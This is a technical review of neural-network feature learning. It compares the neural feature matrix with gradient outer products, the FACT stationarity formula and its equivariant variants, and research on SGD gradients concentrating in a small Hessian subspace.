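Let v and u be a pair of singular vectors of W, so that W maps the unit input direction v to σu, where u is a unit direction among the pre-activations and σ is the amplification. Then v is an eigenvector of the NFM with eigenvalue σ². If u is also an eigenvector of K, with eigenvalue κ, then v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue σ²κ. The NFM and G therefore share these eigenvectors when each u is an eigenvector of K. For the ansatz to hold exactly, the κ must also depend on σ in a way set by s. They must all be equal for s = 1, and proportional to σ² for s = 1/2. A balanced linear network meets the conditions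 on both the eigenvectors and the κ because its K is (W₁W₁ᵀ)^(L−1).

Alignment could arise because W adapts to K or because the later layers, and with them K, adapt to W. Beaglehole and colleagues tested the second possibility by measuring how well the changes in K matched the initial weights, and found that the match got worse during training. They conclude that both processes matter, but that changes in K don't drive the early alignment.

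### The first moments of training

To isolate what training adds, write W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ holds the starting weights and Δ the change. The NFM then splits into four parts:

WᵀW = ΔᵀΔ + W₀ᵀΔ + ΔᵀW₀ + W₀ᵀW₀

G splits the same way, with K in the middle of each part. Beaglehole and colleagues call ΔᵀΔ the centred NFM and ΔᵀKΔ the centred AGOP. Both are zero when training begins, so the question is whether they start growing in the same directions.

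For training example i, let xᵢ be the input to the layer, gᵢ the gradient of the output with respect to h, and rᵢ the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises. With squared error, rᵢ is proportional to the correct answer minus the network's output. Leaving out constant factors, which don't affect a cosine, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = Σᵢ rᵢ gᵢ xᵢᵀ

The vectors gᵢ that appear here are also the ones whose outer products make up K. Each example therefore pushes the layer's output along a direction that contributes to K, which is the main reason for the alignment.

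To make it exact, stack the xᵢ as the rows of a matrix X and the gᵢ as the rows of a matrix B, and put the rᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix R. Then dW/dt = BᵀRX and K = BᵀB. The first time derivatives of ΔᵀΔ and ΔᵀKΔ are zero at the start, because every term in them still contains a factor of Δ. The second derivatives are 2(dW/dt)ᵀ(dW/dt) and 2(dW/dt)ᵀK(dW/dt). Substituting gives

- centred NFM: 2XᵀRB·BᵀRX = 2XᵀR M RX
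- centred AGOP: 2XᵀRB·BᵀB·BᵀRX = 2XᵀR M² RX

where M = BBᵀ is an n × n kernel matrix, whose entry for examples i and j is gᵢᵀgⱼ. The two expressions differ only by one extra power of M, and the errors in R enter both in the same way.

With a single training example, M is a number, so the match is perfect. With two examples, suppose the inputs are perpendicular and of length one, both rᵢ equal 1, and the gᵢ are perpendicular with squared lengths 2 and 1. In coordinates along the two inputs, the centred matrices begin to grow in proportion to diag(2, 1) and diag(4, 1), and the cosine between these is 0.98. Squaring M keeps its eigenvectors but increases the relative differences between its eigenvalues. The match is perfect when all of M's non-zero eigenvalues are equal, because M² is then a multiple of M.

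### A theorem for data on a sphere

Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two second derivatives tends to 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error from an initial output of zero. The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. Both d and the number of examples n grow without limit, with n growing somewhat faster than d but more slowly than d². The target f* must rarely take very large values, and it must have a linear component, meaning that the average of f*(x)x does not vanish. The kernel must be a smooth function of the angle between two inputs.

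The proof relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always nearly perpendicular. Since the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, nearly all the off-diagonal entries of M are close to one constant. M then behaves like a matrix filled with that constant, which has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Both second derivatives approach multiples of (Xᵀy)(Xᵀy)ᵀ, where y is the list of correct answers. The first feature the layer learns is therefore Xᵀy, the input direction that best correlates with the answers. If the target had no linear component, this vector would be too small to dominate the remaining terms.

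The theorem applies only at the instant training starts, and it describes only the change in the weights, not the full weight matrix. Its smoothness condition, read literally, also excludes ReLU, whose kernel has an infinite slope where the two inputs coincide. The theorem does not cover the chain monomial either, although the match there was close, because that ring of products is the same at x and −x and so has no linear component. The assumptions are sufficient for early alignment, but alignment also develops when they do not hold.

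### A dataset that breaks the alignment

The extra power of M can also make the two matrices diverge. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a dataset to make this happen in a network with one hidden layer that squares each pre-activation. They could calculate the second derivatives for this network, averaged over random starting weights. If Y is the diagonal matrix of labels, the centred NFM's second derivative is proportional to (XᵀYX)². The centred AGOP's second derivative contains the same matrix and an additional term, (XᵀYX)(XᵀX)(XᵀYX).

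Examples labelled 0 contribute to XᵀX but not to XᵀYX, so they can change the AGOP without affecting the NFM. The examples labelled 1 varied mainly along one shared direction, which therefore dominated the centred NFM. Those labelled 0 varied least along that direction, in amounts that made the additional term in the AGOP nearly a multiple of the identity, and so nearly the same in every direction. The correlation weakened as the proportion of examples labelled 1 fell. Predictions from random matrix theory closely matched the measured values in networks with 1,024 inputs, hidden units and examples.

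Less contrived data can weaken the alignment too. In another experiment, with Gaussian inputs, the early correlation was lower when the variances of the input directions fell off at a moderate rate than when they were nearly equal or when very few directions dominated. In both of those extreme cases, the non-zero eigenvalues of M are nearly equal. Gradient descent therefore strongly tends to produce early alignment, but this depends on the data.

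### The scale of the starting weights

Even if the change Δ is perfectly aligned, the full NFM and AGOP also contain the random starting weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two units whose weight matrix starts at c times the identity, and suppose training adds 1 to the first weight. The NFM becomes diag((c + 1)², c²). For c = 10 this is diag(121, 100), which hardly distinguishes the two inputs. For c = 0.1 it is diag(1.21, 0.01), and the learned direction dominates.

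Beaglehole and colleagues found this pattern in ReLU networks trained on the chain monomial. With large starting weights, the final NFM looked like the identity and the AGOP only faintly showed the relevant inputs. With smaller starting weights, the two matrices matched better and both showed the ring more clearly. In related experiments on Gaussian data, smaller starting weights also gave lower error on new examples. For ReLU networks without normalisation layers, shrinking the starting weights is equivalent to enlarging the labels, so the weights must move further relative to their starting size to fit the data.

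If the starting weights are very small and the activation function is smooth at zero, the network starts out almost linear and may have difficulty learning complicated functions unless the weights grow.

Weight decay also removes the starting weights. Under gradient flow, it shrinks their direct contribution to W by a factor of e^(−λt) in both linear and nonlinear networks, so W eventually consists almost entirely of accumulated gradient updates.

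### Speed Limited Optimization

If the match depends on how far the weights move, an optimiser that forces a layer to move should improve it. Beaglehole and colleagues tested this with a rule they call Speed Limited Optimization:

W_ℓ ← W_ℓ − η C_ℓ ∇_ℓ/‖∇_ℓ‖

Here ∇_ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer ℓ's weights, η is the learning rate, and C_ℓ is a speed chosen for that layer. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the layer's weights move the same distance at every step, even when the loss is small. In practice, the denominator also included a small constant so that training could settle near a minimum.

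On the chain monomial, they set the speed to 500 in the first layer and 0.002 in the other two. The match in the first layer came close to 1 at every scale of starting weights they tried, from 0.001 to 1. Both the NFM and the AGOP came closer to the target's EGOP. At the largest scale, the ring was now visible in the NFM, which had looked like the identity after ordinary training. A network with four hidden layers, trained on 4,000 SVHN images, also showed a stronger match and clearer features in its first layer.

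They then tried an adaptive version on a ring of three coordinates, with three hidden layers. At each step, the layer with the worst match got a speed of 20 and the others got 1/20. All the layers finished with the same high match, higher than any layer reached in ordinary training, and the error on new data was lower.

These results support the idea that movement away from the starting weights produces the match. They are weaker evidence that a better match causes better generalisation, since the rule changes the whole course of training, which could produce both improvements. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that the rule may also work because it slows the later layers, which could keep K nearly constant and give the first layer time to align with it. All these tests were on small networks.

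### Later training in nonlinear networks

K normally changes during training, which is the main obstacle to extending the early-time theorem. Each update adds a change that reflects K at that step, while the AGOP of the finished network uses the final K. If K has rotated since, the early updates may point in directions that no longer matter. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the contribution from changes in K was small early on but became relevant over longer training. They leave predicting the match at later times as an open problem.

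There are proofs for special cases. Tsikouras and colleagues study SGD on one hidden layer of ReLU units when the target depends on a single direction. Under their assumptions, the hidden units align with that direction, and all the eigenvalues of the trained network's gradient outer product except the largest add up to at most a constant times ε², where ε is a small error tolerance. If the units' weights all lie close to one line, the NFM must also be close to rank one along it, so it matches the gradient outer product. The result covers a trained nonlinear network, but the two matrices have few ways to differ when only one direction is relevant.

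Other work looks for conditions that hold once training has settled, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive FACT from one such condition. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that a layer's representations, weights and gradients all align with one another during training. In their theory, this alignment depends on a balance between regularisation, such as weight decay, and the noise in the gradients. For imperfect alignment, they derive power laws relating the three, which could help explain why the ansatz often needs an exponent. It remains a hypothesis that most hidden layers reach such a state.

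Nyström asks only whether the NFM and AGOP share eigenvectors, with no requirement on their eigenvalues. Two symmetric matrices A and B share a full set of eigenvectors exactly when their commutator, AB − BA, is zero. For the NFM and AGOP, the commutator equals Wᵀ(KWWᵀ − WWᵀK)W, so it vanishes whenever K and WWᵀ share eigenvectors. Nyström splits the misalignment between K and WWᵀ into four exact contributions:

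- misalignment passed back from the next layer
- imbalance between the two layers' weights
- variation in the gradient from one input to another
- the effect of units switching on and off

The last two terms vanish in a linear network, and balance removes the second. The final layer has no misalignment to pass back, so no terms remain, which agrees with the linear theorem.

In nonlinear networks, the contributions to misalignment need not shrink. Nyström trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on a function of two inputs, using 20 random starts. While the loss fell from a tenth to a thousandth of its starting value, the average misalignment between the first layer's NFM and AGOP rose from 0.0134 to 0.0199, on a normalised scale where zero means shared eigenvectors. In the middle layers, large contributions partly cancelled, leaving the misalignment between K and WWᵀ at only about 30%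 of the summed sizes of its four contributions. Layers can therefore be considerably imbalanced even when the match is good.

This is consistent with the earlier results, because the networks had starting weights of ordinary size and the loss included no weight decay. It shows that, as in the linear case, reducing the loss is not enough to improve the match. Nyström proves that the misalignment decays under additional assumptions that don't follow from gradient flow.

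The optimiser also matters, because the early-time derivation assumes that the weights follow the gradient itself. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studies polar updates, which keep the gradient matrix's singular vectors but make its non-zero singular values equal. After long training of ReLU networks, 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue lay in the target's relevant subspace, compared with 29% to 50% for the squared weights. These shares would be equal if the NFM were proportional to the AGOP. The comparison is evidence against s = 1 but does not rule out smaller exponents, because taking a root of the AGOP evens out its eigenvalues and would usually lower its share in the relevant subspace.

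## When does the match fail, and what could replace it?

The Neural Feature Ansatz can fail even in a network that computes its target exactly. In the simplest counterexample, the NFM and the AGOP are still similar, but on one specially built dataset they are almost completely dissimilar. Two alternative formulas relate the NFM to the loss gradient instead of the output gradient. One of them, FACT, is exact when training with weight decay has converged, but describes the weights poorly before then.

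### A ReLU network that can't satisfy the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs. The target is f = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, where [x]₊ is the ReLU of x. The data fall equally often in each of the four quadrants of the plane. A network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases computes this function exactly if W is the identity and both output weights are 1.

Apart from rescaling, no other weights compute f. The gradient of f jumps along each axis, and the gradient of a ReLU unit without a bias jumps only along the line where its pre-activation is zero. One unit must therefore respond only to x₁ and the other only to x₂. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves f unchanged and keeps the NFM diagonal.

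The first entry of the gradient is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second entry depends on x₂ in the same way. Each entry is 1 for half the data, and both are 1 for a quarter of it, so the EGOP has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). The first is larger because the output changes fastest when both units are on and both inputs rise together. The NFM is the identity, so its eigenvalues are equal. Raising the EGOP to a power s changes the ratio of its eigenvalues from 3 to 3ˢ, so no positive power makes the two matrices proportional. Rescaling the units doesn't help either, because it leaves the NFM diagonal, but every positive power of the EGOP has non-zero off-diagonal entries.

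Even so, the cosine between the two matrices is 0.89, and it rises to 0.97 if we take the square root of the EGOP. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1 for every positive s, because both matrices have equal diagonal entries and smaller, equal off-diagonal entries, and subtracting the mean turns any such 2 × 2 matrix into a positive multiple of the same matrix. The counterexample rules out exact proportionality, but it would have passed the usual tests of the ansatz.

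A third hidden unit can restore the match. Tansley and colleagues give it the incoming weights (1, 1) and an output weight of 0, so that it has no effect on the output. The NFM then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), exactly four times the EGOP. Unused units like this one can add any positive semi-definite matrix to the NFM, so in a wide network the function alone doesn't determine whether the ansatz holds. But weight decay would shrink an unused unit's incoming weights toward zero, so training is unlikely to preserve a match obtained this way.

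### The ansatz and accuracy

As Tansley and colleagues also discuss, matching the target's gradient outer product is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be accurate. For example, a model equal to the target plus a large constant has the same gradient outer product as the target but makes very bad predictions.

For the other direction, they use the target (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂, with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. The model f = x₂ ignores the cosine term, which hardly changes the output but has a large derivative, like the rapid sine wave in the earlier example. The target's matrix is diag(n²/2, 1), and the model's is diag(0, 1). With n = 10, the average error is below 0.1, but the cosine similarity between the matrices is about 0.02.

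The ansatz compares a network's weights with the network's own gradients, so it can hold whether or not those gradients resemble the target's. For example, a linear network can compute x₂ with an NFM of diag(0, 1), which satisfies the ansatz perfectly whatever the target is.

### FACT, a formula for the end of training

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive their alternative from the condition for training to stop. Let xᵢ be the input to the layer for example i, ℓᵢ the loss on that example, and uᵢ the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's pre-activations Wxᵢ. Weight decay of strength λ adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the average loss. At a stationary point, the gradient of this total with respect to W is zero:

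λW + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢxᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵀuᵢxᵢᵀ = 0

By the chain rule, Wᵀuᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which we can write as ∇ℓᵢ. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ xᵢᵀ

Moving the layer's input in the direction −∇ℓᵢ reduces the loss on example i fastest. The outer product of −∇ℓᵢ with xᵢ is large when the input is large and the loss is sensitive to it. The sum therefore weights the inputs by their influence on the remaining loss, whereas the AGOP contains only gradients of the output.

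The factor 1/λ is needed because the loss gradients are small at the end of training. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting its data perfectly, and the errors that remain are just large enough to balance the decay. For example, if the model f = wx is trained on one example, x = 1 and y = 1, with loss ½(w − 1)² and weight decay λ = 0.01, training stops at w ≈ 0.990. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is then (w − 1)w ≈ −0.0098, and dividing by −λ gives 0.980, which is w².

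The theorem applies to any weight matrix that affects the model only by multiplying a vector of activations, and it has no exponent to choose. In deep linear networks, where the ansatz needs the power 1/L, Boix-Adsera and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 between FACT and the NFM at every depth they tried. Multiplying the stationarity condition by Wᵀ on the right instead gives a formula for WWᵀ, which describes the directions in the layer's output, information that the NFM lacks. Ziyin and colleagues had already proved both identities as a lemma in their work on representations.

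FACT is a consistency condition, so it doesn't predict the weights from the data alone. The loss gradients on the right-hand side depend on W, and every stationary point satisfies the equation, including poor ones. For example, if W = 0 is a stationary point, both sides are zero. A high correlation between FACT and the NFM therefore confirms that training has converged, but it doesn't explain why training produced these features rather than others.

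### A dataset that separates the two formulas

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also prove that the NFM and the AGOP can be almost unrelated in a trained network. Their network has four inputs and one hidden layer whose units square their pre-activations. The target is τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where τ is small. Almost every example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, an example instead has each coordinate drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2.

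The target's gradient is (τx₂, τx₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (τ, τ, 0, 0) at the common point. The rare examples contribute only terms of size p, so the AGOP of a network that has learned the target is close to τ² times a matrix with 1s in its top-left 2 × 2 block and 0s elsewhere. Someone judging by the AGOP would conclude that the network depends on x₁ and x₂.

The weights, however, must also fit the rare examples, which require the term x₃x₄, and its coefficient is 1 instead of τ. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that can compute the function. By a formula in the proof, the smallest weights for a target xᵀQx give an NFM with the eigenvectors of Q and with eigenvalues equal to the absolute eigenvalues of Q raised to the power 2/3. For the target here, the NFM is proportional to diag(τ^(2/3), τ^(2/3), 1, 1). With τ = 0.02, that is about diag(0.07, 0.07, 1, 1), so the layer mostly amplifies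 x₃ and x₄.

By the theorem, for any power s and any ε above zero, some choice of p, τ and λ makes the cosine between the NFM and AGOPˢ less than ε for every set of weights that minimises the loss. Tuning the exponent therefore can't make the ansatz hold here. To confirm this in practice, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network of 10 hidden units with τ = 0.02 and p = λ = 0.00001, running Adam for a million steps at a learning rate of 0.01. After training, the cosine with the NFM was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

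FACT succeeds because it includes the inputs. At the common point, x₃ and x₄ are zero, so the last two columns of ∇ℓᵢxᵢᵀ are zero. Those columns of FACT therefore come entirely from the rare examples, and the network's errors on these examples must be large enough to offset the weight decay on the weights attached to x₃ and x₄.

The setting is extreme, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues call it degenerate. Only one example in 100,000 was drawn from the random distribution, so a training set of a few thousand would usually contain none. The experiment avoided this problem by training on the exact average loss over the whole distribution. The proof uses even more extreme values, setting p to 10⁻⁸ and λ to 10⁻⁴⁰ for ε = 0.1. A milder mismatch could still arise in practice wherever a network needs certain inputs only for rare examples.

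In this example, the AGOP correctly measures how the output responds to small changes at typical data points, but we cannot infer the weights from those responses.

### Why the formulas usually agree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the usual agreement by comparing the two matrices in a simpler model. A kernel predictor makes its prediction from a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(xᵀMxⱼ), where the matrix M plays the role of the NFM. Both the AGOP and the product FACT·M then have the form

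Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ MxᵢxⱼᵀM

and differ only in the coefficients cᵢⱼ. For FACT·M, the coefficient is k′(xᵢᵀMxⱼ), the slope of the similarity function for that pair of points. For the AGOP, it is the average over all training points x of k′(xᵀMxᵢ)k′(xᵀMxⱼ). Both are measures of how similar xᵢ and xⱼ are.

If the two sets of coefficients are proportional, the ansatz follows from FACT. At convergence M = FACT, so M² = FACT·M, and the proportional coefficients make FACT·M proportional to the AGOP. Taking square roots makes M proportional to AGOP^(1/2), which is the ansatz with s = 1/2. In a kernel model trained on addition modulo 61 (where sums wrap round to 0 at 61), a linear fit between the two sets of coefficients had an R² of 0.987. The argument is a plausible explanation for neural networks too, but the algebra covers only kernels that depend on xᵀMx′.

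### The limits of FACT

FACT requires weight decay because, when the weight decay λ is 0, the stationarity condition makes the terms ∇ℓᵢxᵢᵀ sum to zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that a version based on a kernel approximation of the network might avoid this.

The formula is also very sensitive to incomplete training. Before convergence, the same algebra gives

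FACT = WᵀW − (1/λ)Wᵀ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the total training loss, including the weight-decay term, with respect to W. With a typical λ of 0.0001, the formula multiplies whatever gradient remains by 10,000. This accounts for its low correlation with the NFM during most of training on CIFAR-10 and its late, sharp rise. The AGOP has no such factor and gave the better match during that long earlier period.

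Before convergence, the FACT matrix need not be symmetric or positive semi-definite, while the NFM is always both. The square root of FACT·FACTᵀ can replace it, since it has both properties and also equals the NFM at a stationary point. In the CIFAR-10 runs, this replacement had some correlation with the NFM even while FACT had little.

### Using the gradient of the loss

The ansatz does not contain the loss, which is a natural objection to it because gradient descent changes the weights only through the loss. One reply is that the loss can cancel. At the start of training, the errors enter the NFM and the AGOP in the same way, so the two can align whatever the errors are.

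Ziyin and colleagues make the objection more precise. If a network has the two outputs x₁ and x₂, its AGOP is the identity. If we multiply the second output by 10 and have the loss divide it by 10 again before comparing it with the correct answer, every layer's weights train exactly as before. The NFM is therefore unchanged, but the AGOP becomes diag(1, 100), so the ansatz can't hold for both descriptions of the same network. The problem affects only networks with several outputs, since rescaling a single output multiplies the whole AGOP by a constant.

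They propose replacing the output gradient with the loss gradient:

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ

This formula is called the equivariant NFA, or eNFA. The loss gradients are the same under both descriptions of the network, so the formula is too. With a single output and squared error, ∇ℓᵢ is proportional to the network's error on example i times the output gradient ∇f(xᵢ), so the eNFA is an AGOP that weights each example by its squared error. This weighting would probably help on the dataset that separates FACT from the AGOP, because the errors should be much larger on the rare examples that involve x₃ and x₄.

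The derivation assumes that SGD with weight decay has reached a steady state. With learning rate η, one step on a single example changes W by −η(uxᵀ + λW). Let z be the average squared length of u, and assume that this length is about the same for every example. Writing E for an average over examples, Ziyin and colleagues require three quantities to stay constant on average:

- for W: −E[∇ℓ xᵀ] = λWᵀW, which is FACT
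- for WᵀW: z E[xxᵀ] = λ²WᵀW
- for E[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ]: 2λE[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ] = −z(E[x∇ℓᵀ] + E[∇ℓxᵀ]) + ηz²E[xxᵀ]

Substituting the conditions for W and WᵀW into the last line gives E[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ] = z(1 + ηλ/2)WᵀW, which is the eNFA. Weight decay shrinks the weights and gradients, and in the steady state the learning signal and the noise in the updates together offset this shrinkage.

These conditions are hard to meet together. If both W and WᵀW stay constant on average, the average of ΔWᵀΔW must be zero, where ΔW is the change in one step. Every update must then be zero, so uxᵀ = −λW for every example and W has rank one. Ziyin and colleagues treat this conflict as a main reason why alignment breaks down in real networks, particularly in early layers. The derivation is better read as an explanation of why the matrices tend to align than as a proof that they match.

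To test the formula, they trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers, 100 inputs and 100 outputs on data generated by another network, using SGD with momentum for 100,000 steps. With strong weight decay, the NFM, the loss-gradient matrix and the covariance of the layer's inputs all aligned closely. With weak weight decay, the match between the NFM and the loss-gradient matrix stayed strong while other matches weakened, as their theory predicts. However, they divided every gradient by its length and subtracted the mean before computing the correlations. Dividing by the length stops the size of the error from affecting how much each example contributes, so the experiment doesn't directly test the weighting that distinguishes the eNFA from the ansatz.

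### Which formula for which question

In *FACT*, a newer version of the same paper, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues compare the formulas on the first layer of trained ReLU networks. The table gives each formula's Pearson correlation with the NFM at the end of training. The MNIST networks used weight decay λ = 0.0001 and different numbers of training images, while the CIFAR-10 networks used all 50,000 training images and two values of λ.

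| Formula | MNIST, 1,000 images | MNIST, 2,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | MNIST, 60,000 | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 0.890 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.896 |
| Square root of FACT·FACTᵀ | 0.956 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Square root of AGOP | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| Square root of eNFA | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.797 | 0.714 |

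FACT matched better than the AGOP in every case except the smallest MNIST training set, and its symmetric version matched best in every case. Since FACT is exact at a stationary point, its lower values on CIFAR-10 suggest that training stopped before reaching one. The networks trained only until the loss on a batch fell to 0.001.

The eNFA and the AGOP never differed by more than 0.01 in these networks, so adding the loss made little practical difference. One possible reason is that the errors on the different outputs of trained classifiers tend to be uncorrelated and of similar size, as Ziyin and colleagues report, so weighting by the errors changes the AGOP very little.

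Both matrices' square roots also matched the NFM better than the matrices themselves did, although the steady-state derivation of the eNFA gives a power of 1. Ziyin and colleagues' wider theory allows for a square root. If the loss gradients align with the weights at the layer's output, E[uuᵀ] is proportional to WWᵀ. Multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and W on the right then shows that E[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ] is proportional to (WᵀW)², so the NFM is proportional to the square root of E[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ].

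Anyone with a network's weights can compute the NFM directly, so these formulas are mainly useful for explaining it. For a finished network trained with weight decay, FACT is the better choice because it is exact at convergence and can show which training examples account for a layer's features. It requires the training labels, the loss function and a network that has nearly converged.

The AGOP is more useful for features that are still forming. It can be computed at any point in training, with or without weight decay, and doesn't require the correct answers or the loss. It also measures what the output responds to, even when the weights don't match the AGOP. But it is only an approximate estimate of the weights, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues leave open how to derive a quantity that tracks the NFM more steadily throughout training.

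## What do gradients with respect to the weights show?

Gradients with respect to a network's weights show which changes to those weights would alter the loss fastest. They don't directly show which parts of the input the network relies on. Training can also make almost no progress along the directions in which the weight gradients are largest. The outer products of these gradients therefore differ from the AGOP, although the two are related within a single layer.

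### Weight space and input space

List all p weights of a network as one vector θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient with respect to θ of the loss on example i. The weight-gradient outer product for that example is gᵢgᵢᵀ, and its average over the data is

F = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

F is the second moment of the gradient. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, F is also called the empirical Fisher matrix. The ordinary Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model's predicted probabilities instead of the recorded answers. For a unit vector v in weight space, vᵀFv is the mean squared rate at which the losses on individual examples change as the weights move along v.

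A linear model shows how different F and the AGOP can be. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with squared error ½(f − y)². The gradient of f with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂), so the AGOP is wwᵀ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (f − y)(x₁, x₂), so F is the average of (f − y)²xxᵀ. The AGOP depends only on the weights, while F also depends on the inputs and the errors. If the model fits every example exactly, F is zero, but the AGOP is still wwᵀ.

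The matrices also differ in size. The AGOP has d² entries for d inputs, while F has p² entries for p weights. For a small transformer with 290,000 weights, F would have about 84 billion entries, so researchers usually study one layer at a time or compute only a few leading directions.

### The connection within one layer

As in the derivation of FACT, let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's pre-activations, Wx. The weight in row a and column b multiplies x_b and adds the result to the a-th pre-activation, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is u_a x_b. For one example, the layer's weight gradient is therefore the matrix uxᵀ. Multiplying it by its transpose on either side gives

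(uxᵀ)(uxᵀ)ᵀ = |x|² uuᵀ

(uxᵀ)ᵀ(uxᵀ) = |u|² xxᵀ

For example, if u = (1, 2) and x = (3, 0, 4), the first product is 25uuᵀ, with rows (25, 50) and (50, 100). The second is 5xxᵀ, a 3 × 3 matrix. It has the same shape as the AGOP at this layer, but its leading direction is the input x, regardless of what the network does with x.

The matrix uuᵀ is more closely related to the AGOP. Since Wᵀu equals ∇ℓ, the loss gradient at the layer's input,

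Wᵀ(uuᵀ)W = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ

Averaging this over examples gives the matrix in the equivariant NFA. If the network has a single output f and ∂ℓ/∂f is not zero, dividing ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ by (∂ℓ/∂f)² gives the example's contribution to the AGOP.

This conversion needs a separate gradient for each example, but training normally computes only their average, G = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢxᵢᵀ. Its outer product is

GGᵀ = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢᵀxⱼ) uᵢuⱼᵀ

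which also contains products between different examples. Two examples with the same x and opposite u give G = 0, even if the loss on each is very sensitive to the layer's input.

### Gradients in a small subspace

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that soon after training begins, a network's weight gradient lies mostly within a few directions, even though the weight space has thousands or millions of dimensions.

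They defined those directions with the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes along a direction. When the loss is squared error and the errors are small, the Hessian is approximately the average outer product of the gradient of the *output* with respect to the weights. F is the same average with each example weighted by its squared error.

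In a classifier with k classes, about k of the Hessian's eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the directions orthogonal to it form the bulk. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant subspace for a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In all three, this share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. The subspace changed little after the first hundred or so steps.

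For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine between g and Hg, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. They estimated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace and far lower for a random vector in the whole weight space. The averages late in training ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The two lowest came from networks trained on random labels, which offer no rule that would carry over to new images. Concentrated gradients therefore don't show that a network is learning useful features.

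Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly in this subspace. A small gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η|g|². If nearly all of g lies in the dominant subspace, dropping the rest of g should hardly affect how much the loss falls.

### Training with and without the dominant directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this suggestion directly. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the component of the gradient in the dominant subspace had more than 95% of the gradient's full length, on a running average, they compared three ways of continuing:

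- ordinary SGD
- Dom-SGD, which keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace
- Bulk-SGD, which removes that part and keeps the rest

They recomputed the subspace at every step. With Dom-SGD, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. The networks still had plenty to learn, since training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

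The concentration came mainly from the noise in computing each gradient on a small batch. When Song and colleagues switched to gradients over the full training set, with a small learning rate, the dominant share quickly dropped to nearly zero. It returned as soon as they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space.

They explain this with a loss that has only two weights, L = ½(1000x² + y²). It forms a valley that is steep along x and slopes gently along y. SGD chooses at random between two batch losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L. Suppose the weights have reached the valley floor at (0, 0.5). The full gradient there is (0, 0.5), which points along y, but the batch gradients are (50, 0.5) and (−50, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step moves x to either −0.005 or 0.005. The full gradient's x component then has size 5, while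 its y component is still about 0.5, so more than 99% of the gradient's length comes from x. But moving x back to zero would lower the loss only from about 0.1375 to 0.125. Only moving along y can remove the remaining 0.125.

F is misleading in this example too. Averaging the outer products of the two batch gradients on the valley floor gives diag(2500, 0.25), so x appears 10,000 times as important as y, although x is already at its best value. Averaging the gradients first gives (0, 0.5), which is the useful direction. The cancellation removes noise here because the goal is to find which way to move the weights. For the function x₁x₂, the goal was to find which input directions matter, and averaging the input gradients before taking the outer product hid both of them.

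More generally, if the loss is quadratic and has slope g and curvature h along some direction, moving along it can lower the loss by at most g²/(2h). This bound can be small even when the slope is large, if the curvature is also large, so the directions with the largest gradients need not be those that reduce the loss most.

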